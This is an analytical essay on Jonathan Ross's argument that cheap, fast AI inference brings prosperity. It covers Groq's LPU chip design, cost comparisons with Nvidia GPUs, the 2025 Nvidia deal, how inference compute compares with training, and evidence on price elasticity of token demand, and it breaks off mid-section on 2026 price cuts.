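# Jonathan Ross's argument that abundant AI inference brings prosperity

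## How a chip shortage at Google led to Groq, 2013 to 2023

Jonathan Ross, the engineer who started the project behind Google's own AI chip and later founded the chip company Groq, argued between 2023 and 2025 that running AI models will need far more computing than training them. He said that a shortage of computing for running models is the main limit on AI, and that making this computing cheap and fast will bring broad prosperity. He became chief software architect at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, after its deal with Groq in December 2025.

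Ross's argument depends on how a language model runs. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a chip multiplies with the user's text. Training sets those weights before anyone uses the model, and inference runs the trained model to answer a request. Both need compute, meaning chips and the power and data centres that run them. Most of the chips are GPUs, general parallel processors mainly from Nvidia.

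A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A chip can also process several requests together, and the number of requests is called the batch size.

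### The speech model and the TPU

Ross traces his interest in inference to a lunch in New York, where he worked on advertising for Google. In his interview with Julia Turc, *An endless demand for compute* (2026), he recalls that the speech recognition team had trained a model that transcribed better than people did but could not put it into general use, a kind of event he calls a "success disaster". Google had so little compute to run the model that the team offered it only on Nexus phones, Google's own Android line.

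Ross took the problem on as a 20% project, Google's term for work that employees choose themselves and do in part of their time. He moved the speech model onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and turned the result into a more general design. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, then compared the design with what Google was going to spend on capacity and favoured making a dedicated chip, which became the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In Social Capital's *The future of AI compute*, a Groq investor says that Ross did his advertising job by day and worked on the accelerator at night.

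These accounts come from Ross or from someone with money in his company, and Ross is the only source for the claim that the model beat human transcribers. There is better evidence for the shortage. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) dates Google's decision to 2013, when a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. So Ross had seen inference become the bottleneck after training had succeeded, several years before most of the industry had reason to think about it.

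### What AlphaGo taught him, and what the ratings show

A second episode persuaded Ross that faster inference also improves a model's answers. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, was to play five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Ross says in Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds* that a test game went badly, and the AlphaGo team emailed to ask whether the TPU was as fast as they had heard. His group spent 30 days recompiling the program for it. "Even though the model didn't change, it performed dramatically better," he said. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

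A faster chip would help AlphaGo play better because the program could examine more positions in the time allowed. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead through possible lines of play, using neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, measured the effect of more hardware by running AlphaGo on different numbers of processors at two seconds a move. They used Elo ratings, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games. AlphaGo rated 2,181 with one GPU and 2,890 with eight. After that the gains shrank. A version distributed over many machines rated 2,937 with 64 GPUs and 3,168 with 280.

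The size of the gain Ross remembers is harder to confirm. A machine-written summary of his interview with David Senra, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026), puts AlphaGo at 3,200 Elo on GPUs and 3,900 on LPUs (Groq's chips). The reference to LPUs must be a mistake, since Groq had not made a chip when the match took place. The programme's own notes on Podbean credit the TPU. Another summary, Podcast Alpha's *Jonathan Ross on Groq* (2026), gives the same model's gain as a little over 300 points.

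The published ratings are close to the first pair of figures. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, running on 176 GPUs, and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, running on 48 TPUs. The gap is 595 points, not 700. But the later version also had larger networks, which DeepMind had trained for longer and partly on new games, and the published ratings don't separate the effect of the chips from that of the better networks. In the 2016 experiment, going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28 points, which suggests that the better networks accounted for much of the gain, though some of that flattening probably came from the overhead of coordinating so many machines. Ross may have in mind an internal test of one model on both chips, which would fit the figure of 300.

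DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, ran on four TPUs and beat the version that had defeated Lee, which ran on 48, by 100 games to none. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this mainly to a better algorithm. Ross's lesson still holds in a weaker form. More inference improves a system that can use it, but a better method can help more than a lot of hardware.

Ross uses essay writing to explain why language models benefit from fast inference. Someone who can't use the backspace key will write a poor essay, and picking the best of ten such essays helps only a little. Letting one writer revise ten times helps much more, but it takes a long time unless each revision is fast.

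### How the LPU works

As word of the TPU spread, other companies tried to recruit Ross. One urged him to make sure that Google was not the only company with such a chip. He told Masters of Scale that going from one company to two seemed a small improvement, and that he wanted everyone to have access. He founded Groq in 2016 with two technical ideas. The first was to design the software before the chip, because engineers had to tune software by hand for every AI chip, including the TPU. The second was to spread each model over many chips, because the number of chips was doubling every 18 to 24 months and a designer could treat the supply as infinite.

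Groq first called its chip the Tensor Streaming Processor and later the Language Processing Unit, or LPU. Its biggest difference from a GPU is the memory. A GPU stores a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and holds tens of gigabytes. The LPU stores them in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, and *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a Groq chip with only 220 MiB (about 230 MB) of it.

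Groq's engineers also gave the chip an unusual layout, sorting its parts by function into vertical strips, so that one strip only stores data and another only does arithmetic. On a conventional chip with many cores, each core has its own arithmetic units, memory access and control. In Groq's design, data flows sideways across the strips while instructions travel up them, and an operation happens where the two meet. Abts and colleagues compare it to an assembly line with a conveyor belt. To add two lists of numbers, the memory strips place both lists on the belt, an arithmetic strip adds them as they pass, and a memory strip takes off the result. A chain of such steps can run without sending intermediate results back to memory.

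For this to work, the data and the instruction have to arrive in the same clock cycle. The compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, works out all the timing before the program starts. Most processors settle part of their timing as they run. They have caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and arbiters, which decide which of two competing requests goes first. These raise the average speed but make it uncertain how long any single step will take. Groq's engineers removed both. Their compiler controls 144 queues of instructions and inserts pauses, counted in cycles, wherever something would otherwise arrive early.

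Ross compares training to a five-hour meeting, where nobody minds if a colleague comes half an hour late. He compares inference for a single user to a day of 15-minute meetings, where the schedule works only if everyone is on time.

One chip is far too small for a language model, so the scheduling has to extend across chips. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that links chips directly to one another, without the separate switches of an ordinary network, where traffic queues unpredictably. The compiler schedules every transfer on every link, and the chips continually compare their clocks to stay synchronized. The largest system in this design has 10,440 chips and more than 2 TB of SRAM.

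### Why decode is slow on a GPU

Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. To write one token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight, which means moving 70 GB out of memory. The arithmetic on each weight is trivial by comparison, so the speed of the memory sets the limit:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

HackerNoon's *Groq's deterministic architecture is rewriting the physics of AI inference* gives a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s for Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU. Dividing that by the 70 GB of weights read for each token gives a limit of about 48 tokens a second, which more arithmetic units would not raise. The limit mostly doesn't apply to prefill, because one pass over the weights serves all the tokens in the prompt.

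According to Abts and colleagues, an LPU can load 400,000 weights from memory into its arithmetic units in under 40 cycles at 900 MHz. That is at least 9 TB/s, nearly three times the H100's rate. But an LPU holds only 230 MB, so storing 70 GB takes at least 304 chips, and more in practice, since the SRAM also has to hold instructions and intermediate results. In exchange, several hundred chips can each read their own small share of the model at that speed. They don't reach the sum of their bandwidths, because a model's layers run one after another and the chips have to pass results along.

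The comparison with a single GPU somewhat overstates Groq's advantage, because operators can divide a model among GPUs too. Eight H100s together read 26.8 TB/s from memory, which raises the maximum speed for one user to about 380 tokens a second, before accounting for the time the GPUs spend exchanging results.

GPU operators have a cheaper remedy called batching, in which the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to many requests. With a batch of 100 requests, each user still gets at most 48 tokens a second, but the GPU generates up to 4,800 in total and reads 0.7 GB of weights per token instead of 70 GB. The gains are limited because the GPU must store and read separate data for each conversation, and at some batch size arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Requests may also have to wait for a batch to fill.

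In *An endless demand for compute*, Ross accepts that a GPU with a very large batch gives the lowest cost per token for anyone who can tolerate the slower speed. He says the LPU's advantage is at higher speeds. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, he estimates that a chip with external memory might need a batch of hundreds to make economic sense, while an LPU might need about 10.

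### A chip without a market

Groq introduced itself to the public in October 2019, judging by its own list of posts, and then struggled for years to find buyers. Ross takes some of the blame. He told Senra that learning to manage people probably set the company back three to four years, because he gave a lot of freedom to employees he had not hired to work independently.

The product was also hard to sell. Ross told Masters of Scale that customers already had something that worked, and that switching to a new chip took a lot of work just to get back to the same point. Customers who served language models asked why anyone would want text faster than they could read it. At one point Groq was about three weeks from running out of money. According to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Jonathan Ross*, 80 per cent of employees agreed to exchange salary for equity, and about half cut their pay to the legal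 minimum. Podcast Alpha places this two years before the Nvidia deal, so probably in late 2023.

Groq narrowed its focus to inference only after it had designed its chip. In 2022 Abts and colleagues still presented the system as suitable for both training and inference. Ross says the chip's design predates the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In Futurum Group's *The View from Davos with Groq's Jonathan Ross*, Daniel Newman, an analyst who has invested in Groq, reminded Ross that the chip could at first "do a few different things" and that the company settled on inference later.

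OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon reading a model's replies as it generated them token by token, the use that suits the LPU best. Groq chose Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, to demonstrate the LPU. On 31 August 2023, AIwire (2023) carried the company's invitation to see the model run at 240 tokens a second per user, and on 7 November Groq (2023) announced more than 300. These are the company's own figures, and they are five to six times the single-GPU ceiling calculated above.

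Dated statements by Ross from 2023 are scarce, and the clearest concern speed. In the November announcement he pointed out that a model can't accurately produce the 100th token before the 99th, so adding GPUs does not remove the delay. Ten days later, in SiliconANGLE's *Inside Groq's LPU and its impact on generative AI* (2023), he contrasted chips good at parallel work with chips good at sequential work. The same article mentions Groq's hope of an AI economy "powered by human agency" and open to all, an early and vague form of the prosperity argument. According to Fortune (2024), one of Groq's few newsworthy moments before February 2024 was a sarcastic cease-and-desist letter from Ross to Elon Musk, whose company xAI had named its chatbot Grok.

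## Whether Groq's chip makes inference cheap, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Groq put a chatbot on its website so people could see the LPU's speed for themselves. A developer posted a video on X showing a model from the Paris company Mistral running on Groq's hardware and generating answers of several hundred words in less than a second. Thousands of developers asked for access. Ross told Goldman (2024) that the video was "100% a game changer" (*Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*).

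Outside measurements confirmed the speed. According to *Groq elevates AI processing speeds with advanced chips*, the benchmarking service Artificial Analysis measured Llama 2 70B at a median of 241 tokens a second on Groq and about 18 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

In April 2024 Ross told Chamath Palihapitiya, a Groq investor, that Groq's LPUs were usually five to ten times faster than GPUs and cost about a tenth as much per token (LongPort, *Groq CEO's latest interview*, 2024). Part of his reasoning for the lower cost was that Nvidia had bought up scarce components such as HBM years ahead, so Groq used none of them and made its chip with an older 14-nanometre process.

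### What 576 chips cost

Within days of the video, Patel and Nishball (2024) of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tested the cost claim in *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, using Mistral's open mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral. Groq needed 576 chips to serve the model, arranged in eight racks of nine servers with eight chips per server. A single H100 can hold the model if it handles few requests at once, and two have room for large batches. Groq needs more chips because each LPU has little memory. All 576 together hold about 132 GB, less than two H100s with 80 GB each.

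Each LPU is much cheaper to make, though. Manufacturers cut chips from silicon discs called wafers, and Patel and Nishball estimate that Groq's wafers cost under $6,000 each, against about $16,000 for Nvidia's. Nvidia also pays about $1,150 for the HBM on each H100, plus the cost of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Groq lost some of its saving because it paid a large margin to its design partner, Marvell, and seemed less able than Nvidia to sell chips with faulty parts switched off.

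Groq's wafers are cheap, but its system uses 576 chips. About 70 chips of the LPU's size fit on a wafer, so the silicon costs around $85 per chip, or about $49,000 for the system. The silicon and memory for two H100s cost about $2,800. These rough estimates leave out defects, packaging and margins, but Groq's system clearly has to do much more work than two H100s to justify the cost of its materials.

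Whether Groq's chip makes inference cheap depends on how fast each user wants the text. Eight H100s working together can give each user about 280 tokens a second on Mixtral, or close to 420 with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. But GPUs set up this way serve few people at a time, so each token is expensive. Groq arranges its chips as a pipeline, in which one group works on one user's token while the next group works on someone else's. Patel and Nishball found that Groq had the lower silicon cost per token for this kind of fast service. If the operator instead wants the most tokens per dollar and lets each user wait longer, GPUs can process large batches, and Nvidia's hardware came out about ten times better on that measure.

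That comparison covers only the materials. Groq's system also needed 144 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 144 TB of conventional memory, while eight GPUs need two CPUs. But H100 buyers also pay Nvidia's very large profit margin, and Patel and Nishball priced an eight-GPU server at $350,000. A blog post at 01.me (2024) estimated that enough Groq cards to hold Llama 2 70B would cost $1.8 million, based on a guessed price of $6,000 a card.

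Groq's own price doesn't show whether its chip makes inference cheap. Groq charged $0.27 per million tokens for Mixtral, less than a third of what Mistral charged but about the same as several companies that ran the model on GPUs. Patel and Nishball believed some of those companies were losing money, and asked whether Groq was subsidising its price to attract attention. At that price, one user receiving 480 tokens a second around the clock would bring in about $11 a day. If the 576 chips drew their rated 215 watts each, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $240 a day, so Groq would need more than 20 such users just to pay for power.

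By August 2024 Groq had 300,000 developers, most of them on free access. Ross told Goldman that only a little over 30 customers could pay, because capacity was short. He said Groq intended to get back every dollar it spent on hardware.

Ross's better argument, from *An endless demand for compute*, is that mixture-of-experts models suit the LPU because it needs batches of only about 10, while a GPU needs hundreds. In Mixtral, each token uses two of the eight experts in a layer, so a batch of 64 requests gives each expert only about 16. The operator needs 256 requests to give every expert 64. Groq's fixed schedule can still run these models because the compiler reserves a time slot for an expert and the chip fetches whichever one the token needs.

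This answers the criticism about batching but not the one about capacity. The operator still has to keep every expert in SRAM, including those no current request is using. Mixtral took 576 chips even though it is the type of model that Ross says suits the LPU best.

### The forecast of 1.5 million chips

In the same conversation with Palihapitiya, Ross said that Groq would deploy 100,000 LPUs by the end of 2024 and 1.5 million by the end of 2025. He thought this might amount to half of the world's inference capacity. For comparison, he said that Nvidia had deployed 500,000 H100s in 2023.

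Counting chips this way overstates Groq's capacity, because each copy of Mixtral needs 576 LPUs but only two H100s. So 1.5 million LPUs could run about 2,600 copies, while 500,000 H100s could run 250,000. Groq's copies would be faster, but nothing in Patel and Nishball's figures suggests that one could do as much work as a hundred copies on H100s.

Groq also fell far short of 1.5 million chips. It had deployed about 40,000 by the end of 2024, two-fifths of the target for that date, and would have needed more than 37 times as many a year later. In February 2025 Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion to expand Groq's service there, where it had 19,000 chips, according to the chip analyst Cutress (2025) in *Ho Ho Ho, Groq+NVIDIA Is A Gift*. Ross had said that a second-generation chip, made by Samsung, would start to bring in revenue in 2025, but as of Christmas Eve that year Cutress had seen no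 evidence of it on the market.

Groq was even further from supplying half of the world's inference. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $193.7 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2026. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said inference made up more than 40 per cent of AI revenue. If that share holds for Nvidia's own sales, it sold at least $77 billion of inference hardware that year. Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in 2025.

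### The Nvidia deal

By late 2025 Groq was trying to become a large customer of Nvidia. Its engineers had found that LPUs and GPUs did better together than either did alone. In *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, Ross says that he asked Huang to sell him about 100,000 GPUs, and that Huang thought it might be better to offer the combination to all of Nvidia's customers. The money arrived about three weeks after they first discussed the idea on a call.

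The companies announced the deal on 24 December 2025. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired most of its staff. Babbage, who writes *The Chip Letter*, cites an Axios report that about 90 per cent, more than 400 people, were to move. Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, were among them. Groq kept its intellectual property and its cloud service, and remained formally independent.

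The press put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives $13 billion at closing and $4 billion more within a year. The remaining $3 billion may be Nvidia stock for Groq's employees, whose unvested shares Nvidia agreed to replace at the $20 billion valuation.

The price Nvidia paid does not prove that the LPU was economical. In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology at only $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to a particular asset, which would include the value of an experienced team. The deal did seem at odds with Huang's position, since he had long argued that such chips were inferior to GPUs, as The Information noted at the time.

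Nvidia may also have wanted to remove a competitor, as US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) suspect in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal*. They argue that the companies chose a licence to avoid antitrust review, and they cite a report that the deal ended talks between Groq and OpenAI, which had been considering Groq's chips for some inference. In *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip-building are still unsettled* (Goldman, 2025), the analyst Karl Freund gives a similar explanation and compares the deal to Meta's purchase of Instagram. A company can pay a lot for a rival that serves only part of its market, so the price of the deal is weak evidence about the cost of a token.

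### How GPUs and LPUs now share the work

In March 2026 Nvidia presented Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 new LPUs that works alongside Vera Rubin NVL72, its main rack of GPUs. Each new chip has 500 MB of memory, about twice as much as the old one, which gives the rack 128 GB. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the rack can read that memory at 40 petabytes a second.

In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs do the prefill and the LPUs do all of the decode. The GPUs send the LPUs the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation that the model uses to generate every new token. The LPUs must therefore hold the entire model as well as the cache. A model with 2 trillion weights of one byte each would fill 16 racks, not counting the cache.

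For models of that size, Nvidia can divide the decode stage too. Each layer of a language model first draws information from the earlier text, a step called attention, and then passes the result through a large block of weights called the feed-forward network. The GPUs handle attention because they have room for a long KV cache, and the LPUs handle the feed-forward network. The two racks exchange small intermediate results as they go through the layers. Another option is speculative decoding, in which a small model on the LPUs guesses the next tokens and the large model on the GPUs checks them.

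The first independent speed test came in August 2026, when Nvidia announced full production. Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, and measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second with a 100,000-token prompt and 3,382 with a 10,000-token prompt, so the longer prompt didn't slow the system down. Nvidia's own test on coding questions gave a median of 4,767. A 5,000-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds at 3,431 tokens a second, compared with 83 seconds at the roughly 60 tokens a second that Nvidia gives for today's popular agent tools.

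The test conditions favoured Nvidia. The hardware was in Nvidia's own data centre. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's claim to be four times faster than the nearest alternative compares a private system, measured before release, with services that were handling real customers. The model was also fairly small, and Nvidia has published only a projection for a 2-trillion-weight model running on GPUs and LPUs together.

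The result also shows that reading memory is no longer the main limit on the LPU's speed. Dividing the memory bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second by 31 GB of weights gives a theoretical limit of more than a million tokens a second, hundreds of times the measured speed. When many chips share the work on a single token, they spend much of their time passing small results to one another, and each transfer has a fixed delay however little data it carries. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, explains that extra bandwidth helps little here, and that Groq's clock-by-clock scheduling matters because it shortens the fixed delay. Groq's engineers built this scheduling into the design from the start, and it remains useful.

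The LPX rack still has the old weakness of low total output per chip. ServeTheHome (2026) reports from Nvidia's presentation that one rack can decode a total of 11,000 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, enough for about three users at the full measured speed. By the memory calculation in the previous section, a single H100 with a batch of 100 could in principle reach a similar total, at about 108 tokens a second for each user. Its real output would be lower, and much lower with long prompts, which take up memory and time. Even so, this compares one older chip with a rack of 256 processors.

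With this pairing, Ross therefore concedes most of what the critics said about cost in 2024. He now accepts that GPUs with large batches give the cheapest tokens, and Nvidia sells the LPU as an addition to its GPUs. His claim of a tenth of the cost can be true only at speeds that are hard to reach with GPUs. But he was right that Nvidia's chips did not serve the fastest inference well, and that a different kind of memory could.

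According to Patel and Nishball, none of the companies that ran models on GPUs in 2024 offered a fast service, because they didn't think customers would pay ten times more for it. The two analysts expected this to change once agents became popular, and it has begun to. OpenAI runs a fast version of its coding tool on chips from Cerebras, another company that relies on SRAM, and a slower, more capable version on GPUs, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. The cloud company Nebius will be the first to deploy LPX. What remains of Groq became an Nvidia Cloud Partner in August and also plans to offer LPX.

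Ross's 1.5 million chips may arrive a year late and under Nvidia's name. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* reports an estimate that the manufacturer Foxconn will deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026, which would contain just over 1.5 million LPUs. The same mid-year forecast puts 2026 shipments of the main GPU racks at 12,000.

### Whether speed matters when nobody is waiting

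Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the market for speed will stay important. In *Groq*, his index of pieces on the company, he summed up his view in February 2024 as "Groq is expensive and might not scale". In *The Inference Shift* (May 2026), he makes a broader argument that would apply even if the chips were cheaper.

Thompson separates answering a question from doing a task. Speed is worth paying for when someone is waiting for a reply, but nobody is waiting on an agent that works through the night. The agent needs memory to keep track of everything it has read and done, and an operator can provide more memory for the same money by choosing slower kinds. Thompson expects agents' work to become by far the largest part of inference, because it isn't limited by the number of people or their time. He sees coding, the main use for fast chips today, as an exception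 that will last only while programmers check each step.

Ross drew the opposite conclusion two months later, without naming Thompson. He told Senra that a person can wait a second or two for a response, but an AI system that depends on another one sits idle until the answer comes. When agents call other agents, which call more in turn, the delays add up.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, one after another, and writes 500 tokens in each. At 60 tokens a second the writing takes 28 minutes, and at 3,431 it takes 29 seconds. If the agent also spends 20 minutes running tests and searching files, the whole job shrinks from 48 minutes to a little over 20. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the 57-fold increase in writing speed. This fits Thompson's remark that the ordinary processors that run an agent's tools may come to matter more than the GPUs.

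Thompson infers too quickly that if nobody is watching an agent work, nobody is in a hurry for the result. A company fixing a security flaw wants the work done soon even if its engineers are asleep, and a project that takes a month of agent time is worth more if it finishes in a week. Ross's argument also has a gap, because leaving an agent idle does no harm unless someone values getting the result earlier. Neither gives figures on how much agent work is urgent. Work that can wait until morning will go to whatever hardware produces the cheapest tokens, which by Ross's account is a GPU running a very large batch.

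## Whether inference outgrows training and cheaper compute raises spending, from January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that solved hard problems about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million in GPU time on the final training run of V3, the base model for R1. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

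Ross drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that training scales with the number of researchers and inference with the number of users, and that there are far more users than researchers. R1 is also a reasoning model, which generates thousands of intermediate tokens, something like working notes, before it answers. Each question therefore takes more inference than it used to. He also expected cheaper AI to raise total spending on compute, because people would find so many more uses for it.

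### How soon inference overtakes training

To process one token, a chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations for each token of inference. Training takes about three times as many, because after each forward pass the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, and the backward pass is about twice as much work. So training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Once users have put T tokens through the model, inference has taken 2NT, and the two are equal when

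2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

Model size cancels out when comparing training and inference compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so inference will have used more compute than the training run after about 44 trillion tokens. That is 89 billion questions if each question and answer together take 500 tokens, or 8.9 billion if a reasoning model brings the total to 5,000.

Within a year or so, a popular model can use as much compute for inference as it did for training. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. The research group Epoch AI, in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, compared this with training sets of around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, inference compute would match training compute in ten months. Spending would probably match sooner, because a chip in the decode stage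 spends much of its time waiting for memory, which makes each operation cost more.

But 6ND covers only the final training run, not the many experiments researchers run beforehand to decide what to train and how. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also left out earlier research. If V3's final run made up the same share of its R&D compute as OpenAI's did, inference would need about 460 trillion tokens to match the total, compared with 44 trillion to match the final run alone.

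Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference unclear. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same work as inference. Suppose a lab generates eight attempts of equal length and trains on one. For a model with N parameters, each token it trains on uses 16N operations for generation and 6N for learning. Nearly three quarters of the work is then inference, though the lab will count all of it as training. Ross's claim therefore holds up better as a forecast of which chips labs need than of their budgets.

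His link between training and the number of researchers is weaker. Epoch AI points out that a lab can often use more compute for training to reduce the compute needed for inference, for example by training a smaller model on more data until it matches a larger one. As a rule of thumb, using ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by about 90%. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same performance with 10 units for each. Epoch AI concludes that neither should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more.

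By the same rule, more users mean more training. If that lab's users multiply by 100, its inference bill rises from 10 units to 1,000. By raising training from 10 units to 100, it can cut inference to 100, for a total of 200 instead of 1,010. Training grows tenfold even if the lab hires no researchers. This works only while labs can still trade training for inference, and Epoch AI accepts that they may run out of ways to do so. Inference could then outgrow training, as Ross predicts.

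AI agents also do some of the research now. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, which warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic AI-driven progress. Eight days later Anthropic said it had met that definition, based on what it expects from future models. Agents that design and run experiments need inference to operate and compute for the experiments, and their number doesn't depend on how many people a lab can hire.

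### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

OpenAI's spending in 2024 gave Ross little support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference, so inference made up about 26 per cent of the total. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. It leaves out whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so inference's true share was higher.

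A year later, inference and R&D spending were about equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, around $8 billion of it for inference. So inference spending grew more than fourfold in a year, while R&D spending less than doubled.

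Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. It estimates that the company spent about $2.7 billion on inference, based on a gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion. Inference was therefore about 40 per cent of the combined spending, a similar balance to the one above.

The newest figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. The figure is not split between training and inference. At the 2025 margin, inference would have cost 60 per cent of revenue, or $9.8 billion, more than the whole expense. If the figure covers all of Anthropic's computing, inference now costs the company noticeably less per dollar of revenue than in 2025.

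Ross was right that inference is growing faster than training, at least at OpenAI. But by the end of 2025 neither company was spending far more on inference than on R&D. The balance may be different elsewhere, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs use only a minority of AI compute. For example, a company that rents GPUs to run an open model pays nothing to train it.

### When cheaper compute raises spending

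In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because cheap steam power spread to so many new uses. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant e and the price is p, then

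quantity ∝ p^(−e)

spending = price × quantity ∝ p^(1−e)

Spending rises as the price falls only if e is greater than 1.

Ross says that every decade compute gets 1,000 times cheaper and people buy 100,000 times as much, so they spend 100 times more. A 1,000-fold fall in price multiplies the quantity by 1,000^e, which equals 100,000 when e is 5/3. The result is very sensitive to this number:

| Elasticity | Quantity after a 1,000-fold price fall | Spending |
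| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 250 times as much | falls by three quarters |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | stays the same |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | doubles |
| 5/3 | 100,000 times as much | rises 100-fold |

Ross's figures can't describe the whole history of computing. If spending rose 100-fold every decade, it would grow a trillionfold in six decades. An industry with initial sales of $1,000 would then sell $1 quadrillion a year, roughly eight times the output of the world economy. The rule can hold for a decade or two at most, while spending is still small.

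The argument about DeepSeek depends on the same condition. Suppose a new model needs only a tenth of the compute for each answer, and the price falls in proportion. With an elasticity of 5/3, people want 46 times as many answers and the world needs 4.6 times as many chips. With an elasticity of 0.8, people want about six times as many answers and the world needs over a third fewer chips.

### What buyers do when the price changes

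The best estimate of the elasticity so far comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from many companies through one connection. They estimated the elasticity from 32,539 observations of OpenRouter's prices and daily token counts for open models, which several companies sell at different prices even though the weights are identical.

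Better models cost more and also sell more, so a simple comparison of prices and sales would mislead. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 before allowing for differences between models, and 1.08 when they compared companies selling the same model. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with elasticities from about 0.7 to 1.5, a range that excludes Ross's 5/3.

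Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from other sellers of the same model, which doesn't add to total demand. OpenRouter also directs some requests automatically, partly by price, so a seller can gain business by cutting its price without any customer choosing to switch. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of total demand is substantially smaller, and that their results are evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though, since many are young technology companies and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage.

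Price cuts on OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers got half off two new models, Terra and Luna, while a third, Sol, stayed at full price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes these cuts to more efficient operation. With both reductions, Luna cost a tenth of its original price and Terra two-fifths.

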